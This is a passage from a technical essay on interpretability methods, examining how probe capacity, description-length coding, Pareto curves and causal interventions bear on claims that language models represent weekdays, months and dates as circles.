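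average of ‖P x − t‖² + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose the activations contain two perpendicular planes. In one, the days form a circle in calendar order, with a variance of 1 in each direction. In the other, they form a circle in a different order, such as Monday, Thursday, Sunday and so on, with a variance of 0.01. Without a penalty, the probe can fit either order perfectly. With a penalty, the size of the output circle shrinks to

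v / (v + λ)

of its full radius, where v is the variance in the plane that the probe has to use. If λ is 0.1, the calendar order keeps 1/1.1, or 91 per cent, of its radius. The other order keeps 0.01/0.11, or 9 per cent.

| Penalty λ | Radius, calendar order (%) | Radius, other order (%) | Difference in R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.00 |
| 0.001 | 99.9 | 91 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 50 | 0.25 |
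| 0.1 | 91 | 9 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.17 |

The last column depends on scoring the probe with R². Shrinking a circle doesn't change any angles, so in this noise-free example both orders have a circular error of 0° at every penalty. A researcher who measures selectivity only in degrees would conclude that the penalty had no effect.

The penalty favours directions with high variance, whether or not they contain the circle of interest. If the calendar circle were in the plane with a variance of 0.01 and the other order in the plane with a variance of 1, the percentages would swap. At λ = 0.1, the calendar circle would shrink to 9 per cent of its radius, and selectivity would be −0.82. A probe with a strong penalty will therefore miss a calendar that the network represents faithfully in a plane with little variance.

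The size of λ can also be interpreted only relative to the scale of the activations. Li and Subramani report activation values of up to about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, so the same λ could limit a probe strongly in one model and negligibly in another. It helps to state λ as a multiple of the activations' average variance. Software often sums the squared errors instead of averaging them, and λ must then be multiplied by the number of training examples. For 49 prompts, a λ of 0.1 becomes 4.9.

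The same two planes suggest why dropout is less dependable. In least squares, dropout acts on average like a penalty on each weight, proportional to the variance of the unit that weight reads. If each plane has its own units, the penalty is small where the variance is small. Dropout of 0.4 then shrinks both circles to 60 per cent of their radius, so it doesn't distinguish between them. If both planes are spread over many shared units, dropout behaves more like ridge regression.

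Early stopping separates them better, at least with plain gradient descent, which fits high-variance directions first. When the calendar circle has reached 95 per cent of its radius, the other circle has reached only 3 per cent. Hewitt and Liang used Adam, a training method that can weaken this effect because it adjusts the step size for each weight.

### Description length

A researcher can penalize a probe's complexity instead of choosing a limit for it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) treats probing as a problem of sending labels in as few bits as possible. A sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. If a probe assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so a good probe makes the message short. The receiver also needs the probe, so the bits needed to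 send it count towards the total.

The most direct method is a two-part code, which sends the probe's weights and then the labels. For the weekday prompts, sending 49 labels without a probe takes 49 × log₂ 7, or about 138 bits. At 8 bits per weight, a circular probe on five components takes 80 bits, so using it could shorten the total message. A probe on 4,096 dimensions takes 65,536 bits, so it cannot shorten the message for so few prompts.

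This simple code wastes bits on large probes because most weights don't need 8 bits of precision. Voita and Titov's variational code gives each weight a probability distribution and uses more bits the further that distribution is from one agreed in advance. A weight that can vary widely without harming the predictions adds very few bits.

Their online code never sends the weights. It has four steps:

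1. Send the first 0.1 per cent of the labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels.
2. The sender and the receiver both train the same probe on the labels sent so far, with the same settings and random seed.
3. Use that probe's probabilities to send the next block, which brings the total to 0.2 per cent.
4. Retrain on everything sent so far and repeat, roughly doubling the total each time, until all the labels have been sent.

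A probe that learns from a few examples shortens most of the message, while one that has to memorise labels needs more bits for each label as it arrives. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) calls this "prequential" coding and notes that the code length depends on the learning algorithm. Probes for the real and control labels therefore need the same training procedure.

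Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's tagging task, using a perceptron with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The code lengths are in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real (%) | Accuracy, control (%) | Online code, real | Online code, control | Variational code, real | Variational code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 | 163 | 267 |
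| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 | 85 | 470 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 | 103 | 612 |

On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. The variational code also removed units that the probe didn't need. On layer 1 of the model, the probe's two hidden layers shrank to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

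Voita and Titov found that the real tags had a shorter code than the control in all ten probe settings they tried. For that comparison, the result supports their conclusion that description length does not require a search for the right probe settings. But the size of the gap depended on the probe. On layer 1, the online code ranged from 87 to 96 kilobits for the real tags and from 477 to 790 for the control. Researchers who use the gap as a form of selectivity still need to report the probe's size.

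### Coding an angle

Unlike tags, which are separate categories, angles can take any value, so sending one exactly would need infinitely many bits. Fixing a precision in advance, for example by dividing the circle into 360 bins of 1°, makes the number of bits finite. Sending each angle without a probe then takes log₂ 360, or about 8.5 bits.

A circular probe must assign a probability to every bin. It can use a bell curve wrapped around the circle and centred on the predicted angle, with a width estimated from the labels already sent. The probability of a bin is roughly the curve's height there multiplied by the bin's width. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains that any probability distribution defines a code, in which the code length of an outcome is −log₂ of its probability.

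If the probe's errors have a standard deviation of 10° and the curve has the same width, encoding an angle takes 5.4 bits on average, 3.1 fewer than without a probe. When the error is 30°, it takes 11.1 bits, more than without a probe, so overconfident predictions lengthen the code. Halving the bins to 0.5° adds one bit to every code length, with or without a probe, and leaves the difference unchanged. The real and control labels must still use the same bins.

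Measuring description length doesn't help distinguish the calendar order from a shuffled one if every day appears early in the message. Random tags for a whole vocabulary take hundreds of kilobits to send, but any order of the seven days takes only log₂ 5,040, or 12.3 bits. After the receiver has seen each day once, a lookup table works equally well for the calendar order and for the other 359 circular orders (treating rotations and reflections as the same).

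It makes more sense for the online code to send one whole day at a time, so that each new day tests the probe on a held-out type. If the days form a flat circle, three days determine the probe's map, and the probe can then predict the other four. With errors of about 10°, this saves about 3 bits on the first label for each of those four days, or about 12 bits in total. If the days have no order, there is no such saving.

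### Accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object that a description length depends on the distribution of weights agreed in advance, so a researcher can choose a distribution that favours a preferred probe. They recommend plotting accuracy against complexity instead of combining the two into one number. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and these probes form a curve called the Pareto frontier. They also measure the area under this curve, but recommend always showing the curve with it.

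They found that looking for the simplest probe can be as misleading as looking for the most accurate one. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, word vectors without context gave better part-of-speech accuracy than BERT at every level of probe complexity, measured by the size of the weights. In English, a dictionary that returned each word's label from training was 86 per cent accurate. BERT's advantage became clear only on a harder task, predicting the whole grammatical tree. BERT's area on this task in English was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for a code with a separate vector for each word.

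Seven equidistant days also form a code with a separate vector for each type. A probe can fit the calendar order from such a code as well as from a true circle, so the two cases differ only in the size of the weights the probe needs. If the days are equally spread out in both cases, the weights for a flat circle are only 58 per cent (1/√3) as large. For months the figure is 43 per cent. A plot of accuracy against weight size could show this difference, but noise could easily hide it.

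For one of their complexity measures, Pimentel and colleagues shuffle labels across tokens and test how well the probe fits them in training. This measure needs changing for circles. It makes the five-component weekday probe look very limited, with the expected R² of 0.10 calculated earlier, although the probe can average 0.83 on permuted days. The complexity axis should therefore show how well the probe fits permuted types.

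### Probes that rotate and rescale

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, tried to limit Hewitt and Manning's tree probe by splitting its matrix into an orthogonal matrix, which rotates the activations, and a scaling vector, which then stretches or shrinks each rotated dimension. They tested both versions on BERT, with randomly generated trees as the control. They scored the probes by rank correlation, using new sentences for the real structures and the training sentences for the random ones.

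| Structure | Original probe | Orthogonal probe |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in the grammatical tree | 0.843 | 0.842 |
| Depth in the grammatical tree | 0.856 | 0.858 |
| Distance in random trees | 0.242 | 0.220 |
| Depth in random trees | 0.206 | 0.136 |

The orthogonal probe fitted random trees less well than the original probe did, but fitted real grammar about equally well. Limisiewicz and Mareček also show that the two probes are mathematically equivalent, so the orthogonal one can't have less capacity. The parameter counts confirm this. The original probe's matrix has over a million entries, but the distances it produces depend on only 524,800 independent numbers, which is also how many the orthogonal probe's rotation and scaling vector have for one task. The improvement must have come from how the probe was trained.

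Sharing one rotation between tasks limits a probe's capacity. With eight tasks, one shared rotation and eight scaling vectors have 531,968 independent parameters, compared with about 4.2 million for eight separate probes. Training on all eight tasks together raised the gap between real and random structures from 0.713 to 0.726.

The number of dimensions a probe uses is also informative. The orthogonal probe used 189 of BERT's 1,024 dimensions for distances in the grammatical tree and 399 for distances in random trees. Adding a penalty on the scaling vector cut the random-tree probe to 20 dimensions and lowered its correlation from 0.222 to 0.163. The same penalty cut the probe for distances between word positions to 14 dimensions, but its correlation only fell from 0.979 to 0.975.

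The equivalent constraint for a circular probe is that its two rows must be perpendicular and equal in length, so that it can't stretch an ellipse into a circle. This doesn't stop the probe from fitting an invented order of the days. When the days are equidistant, the probe with the smallest weights already meets the constraint for all 360 possible circular orders. Sharing one probe between English, Spanish and French names helps a little more, because it rules out a separate lookup table for each language. But if the three languages share a code for each day, the probe can still fit any order that is the same in all three.

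### A capacity sweep

No single limit is right for every network, so the best approach is to try a range of limits and report them all. A practical procedure has five steps:

1. **Fix the shape.** Before fitting anything, write down the shape, the order of the labels, the score and the control labels.
2. **Sweep the capacity.** Fit the real and control labels at every limit, for instance with one to six components for the days of the week. Give both the same amount of training, as *Refit the Probe* (2026) did with ten permutations of the labels and three model seeds.
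3. **Choose the limit on separate data.** If the main result needs a single limit, choose it without using the types in the final test.
4. **Test on held-out types or arcs.** Run the control orders through the same test to find the no-structure level.
5. **Report the whole curve.** Show the real and control scores at every limit, as well as the difference between them.

The next table shows an idealized sweep for weekdays. The first principal component of the seven means is unrelated to the calendar, and the second and third contain a perfect circle. This simplifies a pattern that Engels and colleagues often saw in their autoencoder features.

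| Components | R², calendar order | Average R², all 360 orders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A researcher could argue for a circle by reporting only the row for three components, or against one by reporting only the row for six, and either row would be correct for the same activations. Without noise, a probe on three, four or five components would also place a held-out day correctly. With six components, the remaining six days no longer determine the probe's map.

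Choosing the limit with the best result can also make a circle appear by chance. If a researcher tries ten independent limits, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 40 per cent. Neighbouring limits give similar results, so the true chance is lower, but still above 5 per cent. To correct for this, the researcher can search the control orders in the same way, finding the largest lead over the average at any limit for each of the 360 orders, and then check how the calendar order ranks.

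Hewitt and Liang chose their limits on the same development data they reported results on. This probably made little difference with tens of thousands of words, but it could decide the outcome with seven days. New sentences about the same days are not separate data. A researcher could choose the limit on months and test it on days, or use a rule that ignores the real labels. One such rule keeps the largest number of components for which the average order has an R² of at most 0.5. This gives three components for days and five for months before anyone looks at the activations.

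*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fitted its control probes with the penalty chosen for the real probe. This constrains both probes equally, but the penalty may suit the real labels better than the control labels. Testing a range of penalties on the control probe shows whether it would have done much better with a different one.

For dates and other continuous positions, the test should hold out a whole arc. A probe that has learned nothing about the held-out dates and always answers with the nearest edge of the gap has an average error of a quarter of the gap's width, which is 7.5° for a month and 22.5° for a quarter of the year. An error of 8° is therefore evidence that the probe can follow the circle across the gap if the test holds out a quarter of the year, but not if it holds out only a month.

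Plotting the real and control scores separately also shows which of them caused a change in selectivity. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, the control scores hardly changed during training, so for many tasks the selectivity curve was nearly a shifted copy of the real-score curve. A plot of selectivity alone would look the same if the real scores had stayed constant and the control scores had fallen.

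## Does a selective probe show that the network uses the circle?

A selective circular probe shows that the activations contain the angle in a readable form. If the probe also places held-out days correctly, it shows that the days lie on a circle. But it can't show that the network uses the circle, because the control task changes only the probe's training labels, and the comparison doesn't involve the network's output.

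| Claim about the weekdays | What would support it |
|---|---|
| A probe can read the angle | The probe works on new sentences and beats shuffled tokens |
| The activations form a circle | The probe places a held-out day correctly, and the calendar order beats permuted orders |
| The network computes with the circle | Changing the angle in the activations changes the output as the circle predicts |

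A ring alone doesn't show that a network calculates with it. GPT-2 has rings of weekdays and months, but it correctly answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions that Engels and colleagues asked. Guessing would get about 7 and 12 right.

### Setting a new angle

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did much better on the same questions. Mistral got 31 weekdays and 125 months right, and Llama got 29 and 143. Engels and colleagues therefore used these two models for causal tests. In the prompt "Two days from Monday is", they could replace Monday's angle with Friday's. A network that computes with the angle should then answer "Sunday".

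To set the angle, they ran the circular probe backwards. Let x̄ be the average activation over all the prompts, W the matrix that extracts the five leading principal components, and P the probe. The new activation is

x* = x̄ + Wᵀ P⁺ (t′ − P W x̄)

where t′ is the new day's point on the circle and P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P, which finds the smallest change in the five components that gives the desired output. (The printed formula leaves out P W in the last term, but the dimensions only match with it.) Everything outside the probe's plane takes its average value, so no other trace of "Monday" in that activation can influence the answer. The new activation also contains nothing from a real prompt about Friday except Friday's position on the circle.

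The researchers replaced each day with each of the other six, which gave 294 tests, and ran 1,584 similar tests with months instead of days. They compared the method with three others: copying the five principal components from a prompt about the new day, copying the whole activation, and replacing the activation with the average. For each test, they subtracted the logit of the new answer from the logit of the old one. A logit is the raw score a network gives to a possible next token.

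In early layers, setting the angle worked almost as well as copying the whole activation, and usually better than copying the five components. The effect was clearest for weekdays. The weekday score of −2.58 given earlier for layer 8 of Mistral means the new answer was typically about 13 times as likely as the old one. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

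The researchers also tried positions off the circle, at 100 angles and at distances from 0 to 2 times the normal radius. In layer 5 of Mistral, the angle largely determined the model's top answer, and they conclude that the model encodes the day in the angle.

### Would a wrong circle have worked too?

None of the three comparisons uses a probe trained on the days in the wrong order. This matters because the method can also work on days that have no order. Take seven equidistant days again, and let a probe fit them exactly in all six of their dimensions, with the smallest possible weights. Running this probe backwards for the angle θ′ gives an activation that matches day k with strength

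(1/3) × cos(θₖ − θ′)

where a real activation for that day has strength 1. The intended day gets 0.33, its two neighbours get 0.21, and the other four days get negative values. A network that simply picks the best match would therefore switch to the intended day. As the angle changed, its choice would move round the seven days in calendar order, at any distance from the centre. A probe trained on any of the other 359 orders would work equally well.

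Neither the change of answer nor the sweep over angles shows that the days form a circle. The size of the effect is better evidence, because a true flat circle would give the intended day its full strength of 1. But networks rescale their activations before using them, which could hide much of the loss in strength. Repeating the interventions with permuted days would show how much of the effect depends on the calendar order.

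The intervention in the sparse autoencoder's plane is more convincing, because a linear probe can't rearrange the days within a plane found without labels. The intervention's score of −2.01 means the new answer was typically about 7 times as likely as the old one. Mistral can therefore take the day from a plane in which the days really form a ring.

This still doesn't show how Mistral does the arithmetic. It might add two days by rotating the angle by 102.9°, or it might map each of the seven points to a stored answer. Both methods use the plane that contains the ring, but only rotation depends on how the days are arranged around it.

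### Removing the probe's plane

Fadnavis and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion about dates. They asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as how many days lie between 15 March and 22 June, which it answered correctly 42 per cent of the time. At layer 1, their circular probe read the day of the year with an R² of 0.981. They then removed the probe's plane from the activations:

x → x − UᵀU x

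where the rows of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the plane. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, about as much as after removing random directions.

They also trained a search to find the directions whose removal harmed performance most. Removing two such directions lowered accuracy to 4 per cent, and removing four lowered it to zero. Removing random four-dimensional subspaces lowered accuracy by 0.04 points on average. Searches in three other models, with up to 9 billion parameters, found four-dimensional subspaces whose removal lowered accuracy by between 44 and 51 points.

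Fadnavis and colleagues conclude that the probe reads the date from directions that the model doesn't use in its computation. The high probe score is weak evidence that the model uses the circle, since a similar probe scored 0.956 on an untrained network. It is less clear whether the removal experiment shows that the model doesn't use the circle.

The result is compatible with the weekday interventions. Engels and colleagues averaged out everything except the angle to test whether the angle was sufficient, whereas Fadnavis and colleagues removed the angle to test whether it was necessary. If a network stores the same information twice, each copy is sufficient but not necessary. The tasks also differ, since adding days to a weekday is a cyclic problem, while counting the days between two dates depends on the lengths of the months.

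### What an angle of 88° means

For the second, geometrical part of the argument, Fadnavis and colleagues measured the principal angles between the probe's subspace and the searched one. Two k-dimensional subspaces have k principal angles. The smallest is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. The next is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that pair, and so on. The average principal angle was about 88°, nearly a right angle.

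Two random subspaces would give almost the same result. In d dimensions, the squared cosines of their principal angles add up to k²/d on average, so a typical angle is

arccos √(k/d)

For Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, this angle is 88.3° when k is 2 and 87.6° when k is 4. The measured averages were 88.3° and 87.9°. In so many dimensions, small subspaces are nearly perpendicular unless something aligns them. The measurement shows that the probe and the search did not find the same directions, but not that the probe's directions are useless.

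The paper's own comparisons make this clear. The table gives the results for several four-dimensional subspaces.

| Directions removed | Mean angle to the searched subspace | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Circular probe | 87.9° | 0.6 |
| INLP, which removes one probe's directions after another | 88.1° | 0.0 |
| LEACE, which makes a label unreadable to linear probes | 86.8° | −1.0 |
| Mean-Projection, which uses the average activations for each label | 87.3° | 18.5 |
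| Leading principal components | 86.7° | 18.5 |
| Random | 87.6° | 0.04 |
| Searched for damage | 0° | 42.0 |

The leading principal components are almost as far from the searched subspace as the probe is, yet removing them cut the model's accuracy by nearly half. LEACE's directions lie at practically the same angle, and removing them did no harm. The angle therefore doesn't show whether a network needs a subspace.

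Mean-Projection is especially relevant to the circle because it removes the main directions in which the average activations for different dates differ, and a circle of dates consists of those differences. Removing these directions caused a drop of 18.5 points. The probe's weights need not point in the same directions. Least squares fits weights that cancel noise, and these can point in directions in which the activations hardly vary. Removing the probe's four-dimensional subspace took away about 3 per cent of an activation's length, slightly less than the 4 per cent for a random subspace. So removing it may have taken away the best directions for reading the circle while leaving most of the circle in place.

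### Why removal can be harmless

Redundancy is another possible reason. Suppose an activation contains the angle in two planes, one slightly noisier than the other. A probe will rely mostly on the cleaner copy. Removing that copy leaves the other, so the network may give the same answers as before.

LEACE should also remove redundant copies that a linear probe could read from the same activation, and it didn't reduce accuracy either. This is better evidence that the model can answer without the yearly wave than removing one probe's plane. But the months could still be distinguishable, because twelve unordered months can occupy eleven dimensions and removing four leaves seven. To look up the number of days between March and June, a network has to distinguish the months but doesn't need to represent them in a circle.

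The prompt may also hold copies of the angle at other positions. Fadnavis and colleagues say in their supplement that they removed the angle at "the pre-token position", which seems to mean the last position before the answer. If so, the activations at the dates kept their angles, and attention in later layers could still read them. They found that the attention heads that mattered most for durations were in layers 11 and 12, well after the removal at layer 1. Removing the angle at every date token would be a stricter test.

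### A subspace chosen for its damage

The searched subspace also needs controls. A four-dimensional subspace of 2,304 dimensions has 4 × 2,300 = 9,200 free parameters, and the search used 232 prompts to set them. The damage extended to 100 separate test prompts. But the search could use any way of breaking the model, while the random subspaces it was compared with weren't optimized.

Several results suggest that the removal did more than erase the dates. The searched directions contained about 19 per cent of an activation's length, nearly five times as much as random directions, so the random control matched the number of dimensions removed but not the size of the change. After the removal, the model no longer began its answers with a whole number. Its loss, the average of −ln p for the correct answer, rose by 68.8, which means it almost ruled out the correct answer. A model that knew nothing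 about the dates and guessed evenly among 365 durations would have a loss of only 5.9.

The subspace was also more active at some tokens that contain no date. It accounted for 11.3 per cent of the squared length of the activation at the final "is" and 13.0 per cent at the space after the month, but 5.0 per cent at "January", so it may partly encode the form of the question. When Fadnavis and colleagues tried another family of question templates, removing the same subspace roughly halved accuracy, from 17.5 to 8.5 per cent.

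Removing the subspace did not reduce accuracy on 160 arithmetic and counting questions. On 80 questions about what remains after taking some items away, accuracy fell from 37.5 to 27.5 per cent. The damage was therefore fairly specific to durations, although it isn't clear which part of the task it affected.

There may also be more than one such subspace. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, removing a four-dimensional subspace found by search lowered performance by 44 points, and removing a twelve-dimensional one lowered it by 35. The larger subspace could have contained the smaller one, but the two shared no direction, even approximately (no principal angle had a cosine above 0.95).

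A fair control would run the same search for a target unrelated to dates, make a change of the same size, and compare the damage. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment with scrambled labels, the fitting procedure alone reproduced most of the effect.

### Brackets

Sharma and colleagues ran similar removal tests on their two-layer bracket transformers, where they knew the right answer to every step. To close a bracket correctly in a sequence such as ([{}]), the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could also read nesting depth (correlation with the true values 0.67) and, less well, the distance between two brackets in the tree (0.35).

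Removing the probe's two main directions for distance had no effect on accuracy for brackets at least ten positions apart. Removing the main eight lowered it by 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.485 for eight random directions. Removing random directions does much more harm here than in Gemma because these networks have only 64 dimensions. But when the researchers blocked attention from a closing bracket to its partner, accuracy fell by 0.967, compared with 0.014 when they blocked a random connection.

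The network clearly depends on that one connection, but a further experiment suggests that it also uses depth or distance, although it at first appeared not to. The researchers removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that determine where attention goes. With eight to 32 dimensions removed, attention to the correct bracket fell by between 0.78 and 0.89. They conclude that the attention mechanism probably uses the geometry that the probes read.

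The timing may explain the difference. The probes read the output of the last block, after the network has already found the matching bracket. If the researchers removed the directions at the same point, it was too late to disturb the search. A harmless removal shows at most that later steps don't need the directions. A test of a weekday circle should therefore remove it at several layers, including those before the network uses the day.

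### Steering along the ring

The clearest recent evidence that a network uses the circle comes from *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a paper by the interpretability company Goodfire. Researchers asked Llama-3.1 8B questions such as "What day comes five days after Sunday?" and found rings in both its activations and its outputs. When the model answers "Monday", for example, it gives Sunday and Tuesday higher probabilities than Thursday. A probe cannot have created this order, because it appears in the model's own output probabilities.

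The researchers fitted a curve through the activations for the seven days and moved an activation along it. The model's most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday and then Friday. When they moved the activation in a straight line instead, the model began to predict words that aren't days of the week. On an evenly spaced ring, the line from Monday to Friday passes within 0.22 radii of the centre, far from any activation the model normally produces.

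The straight line isn't quite a fair comparison, however, because the curve passes through the activations for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in order. The answers should follow that order whenever the model distinguishes the days. A curve through the days in a shuffled order might move the answers through that order just as cleanly. Testing such a curve as a control would show whether the ring matters or only the seven points on it.

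Goodfire also ran the experiment in reverse, searching for changes to the activations that would make the outputs follow the ring that the outputs form. The resulting path through the activations had a similar shape to the fitted curve. This is stronger evidence, because the search did not use that curve. Both paths produce the same seven answers, so they had to come close at the seven days, and the informative part is how well they agree between days. The post shows this agreement in a plot but doesn't measure it.

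### Causal tests can fit anything too

Causal tests avoid one weakness of probes because they measure the network's output. But like probes, they can have too much capacity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* for tests of whether a network carries out a particular algorithm.

Such a test begins with an invertible map that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. Some of these coordinates stand for a variable in the algorithm, such as the starting day. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies those coordinates from one run to the other, maps the result back to an activation and lets the network finish. The test succeeds if the network gives the same answer as the algorithm does after the same swap. The share of successes is called interchange intervention accuracy.

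The theorem states that, if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect one exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
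5. The network solves the task.

The conditions are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second one, if rounding is ignored. Because every input has its own activation, a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table, identifying the input and sending each swap to an activation that produces the required answer. This doesn't require the network to arrange its information in any particular way.

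The experiments show that training can find such maps even for networks that can't do the task. In one task, the network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors matched, meaning that the vectors were equal within both pairs or unequal within both. With linear maps, two of the algorithms fitted a trained network much less well at its third layer, but with nonlinear maps they fitted almost perfectly at every layer. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still reached more than 80 per cent.

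A second task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with random versions of all these models. Linear maps came close only for the trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. The researchers find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps.

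The nonlinear maps failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. They had learned something about particular names, much as a probe can learn a list of days. Held-out types are therefore as useful in causal tests as in probing.

For the weekday circle, a researcher could fit the probe without Wednesday and then set the angle to 102.9°, where Wednesday should be. If the days form a flat circle and the network uses it, the network should answer as if the prompt had said "Wednesday". If the days are equidistant and unordered, the resulting activation would resemble Tuesday and Thursday more than Wednesday, and the network should answer as if the prompt had named one of those two days. A test of this kind has already succeeded for the number helix on held-out numbers, and a randomised version of the helix had no causal effect. The test requires a particular answer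 rather than just a drop in performance, so a network that has merely stopped working would fail it.
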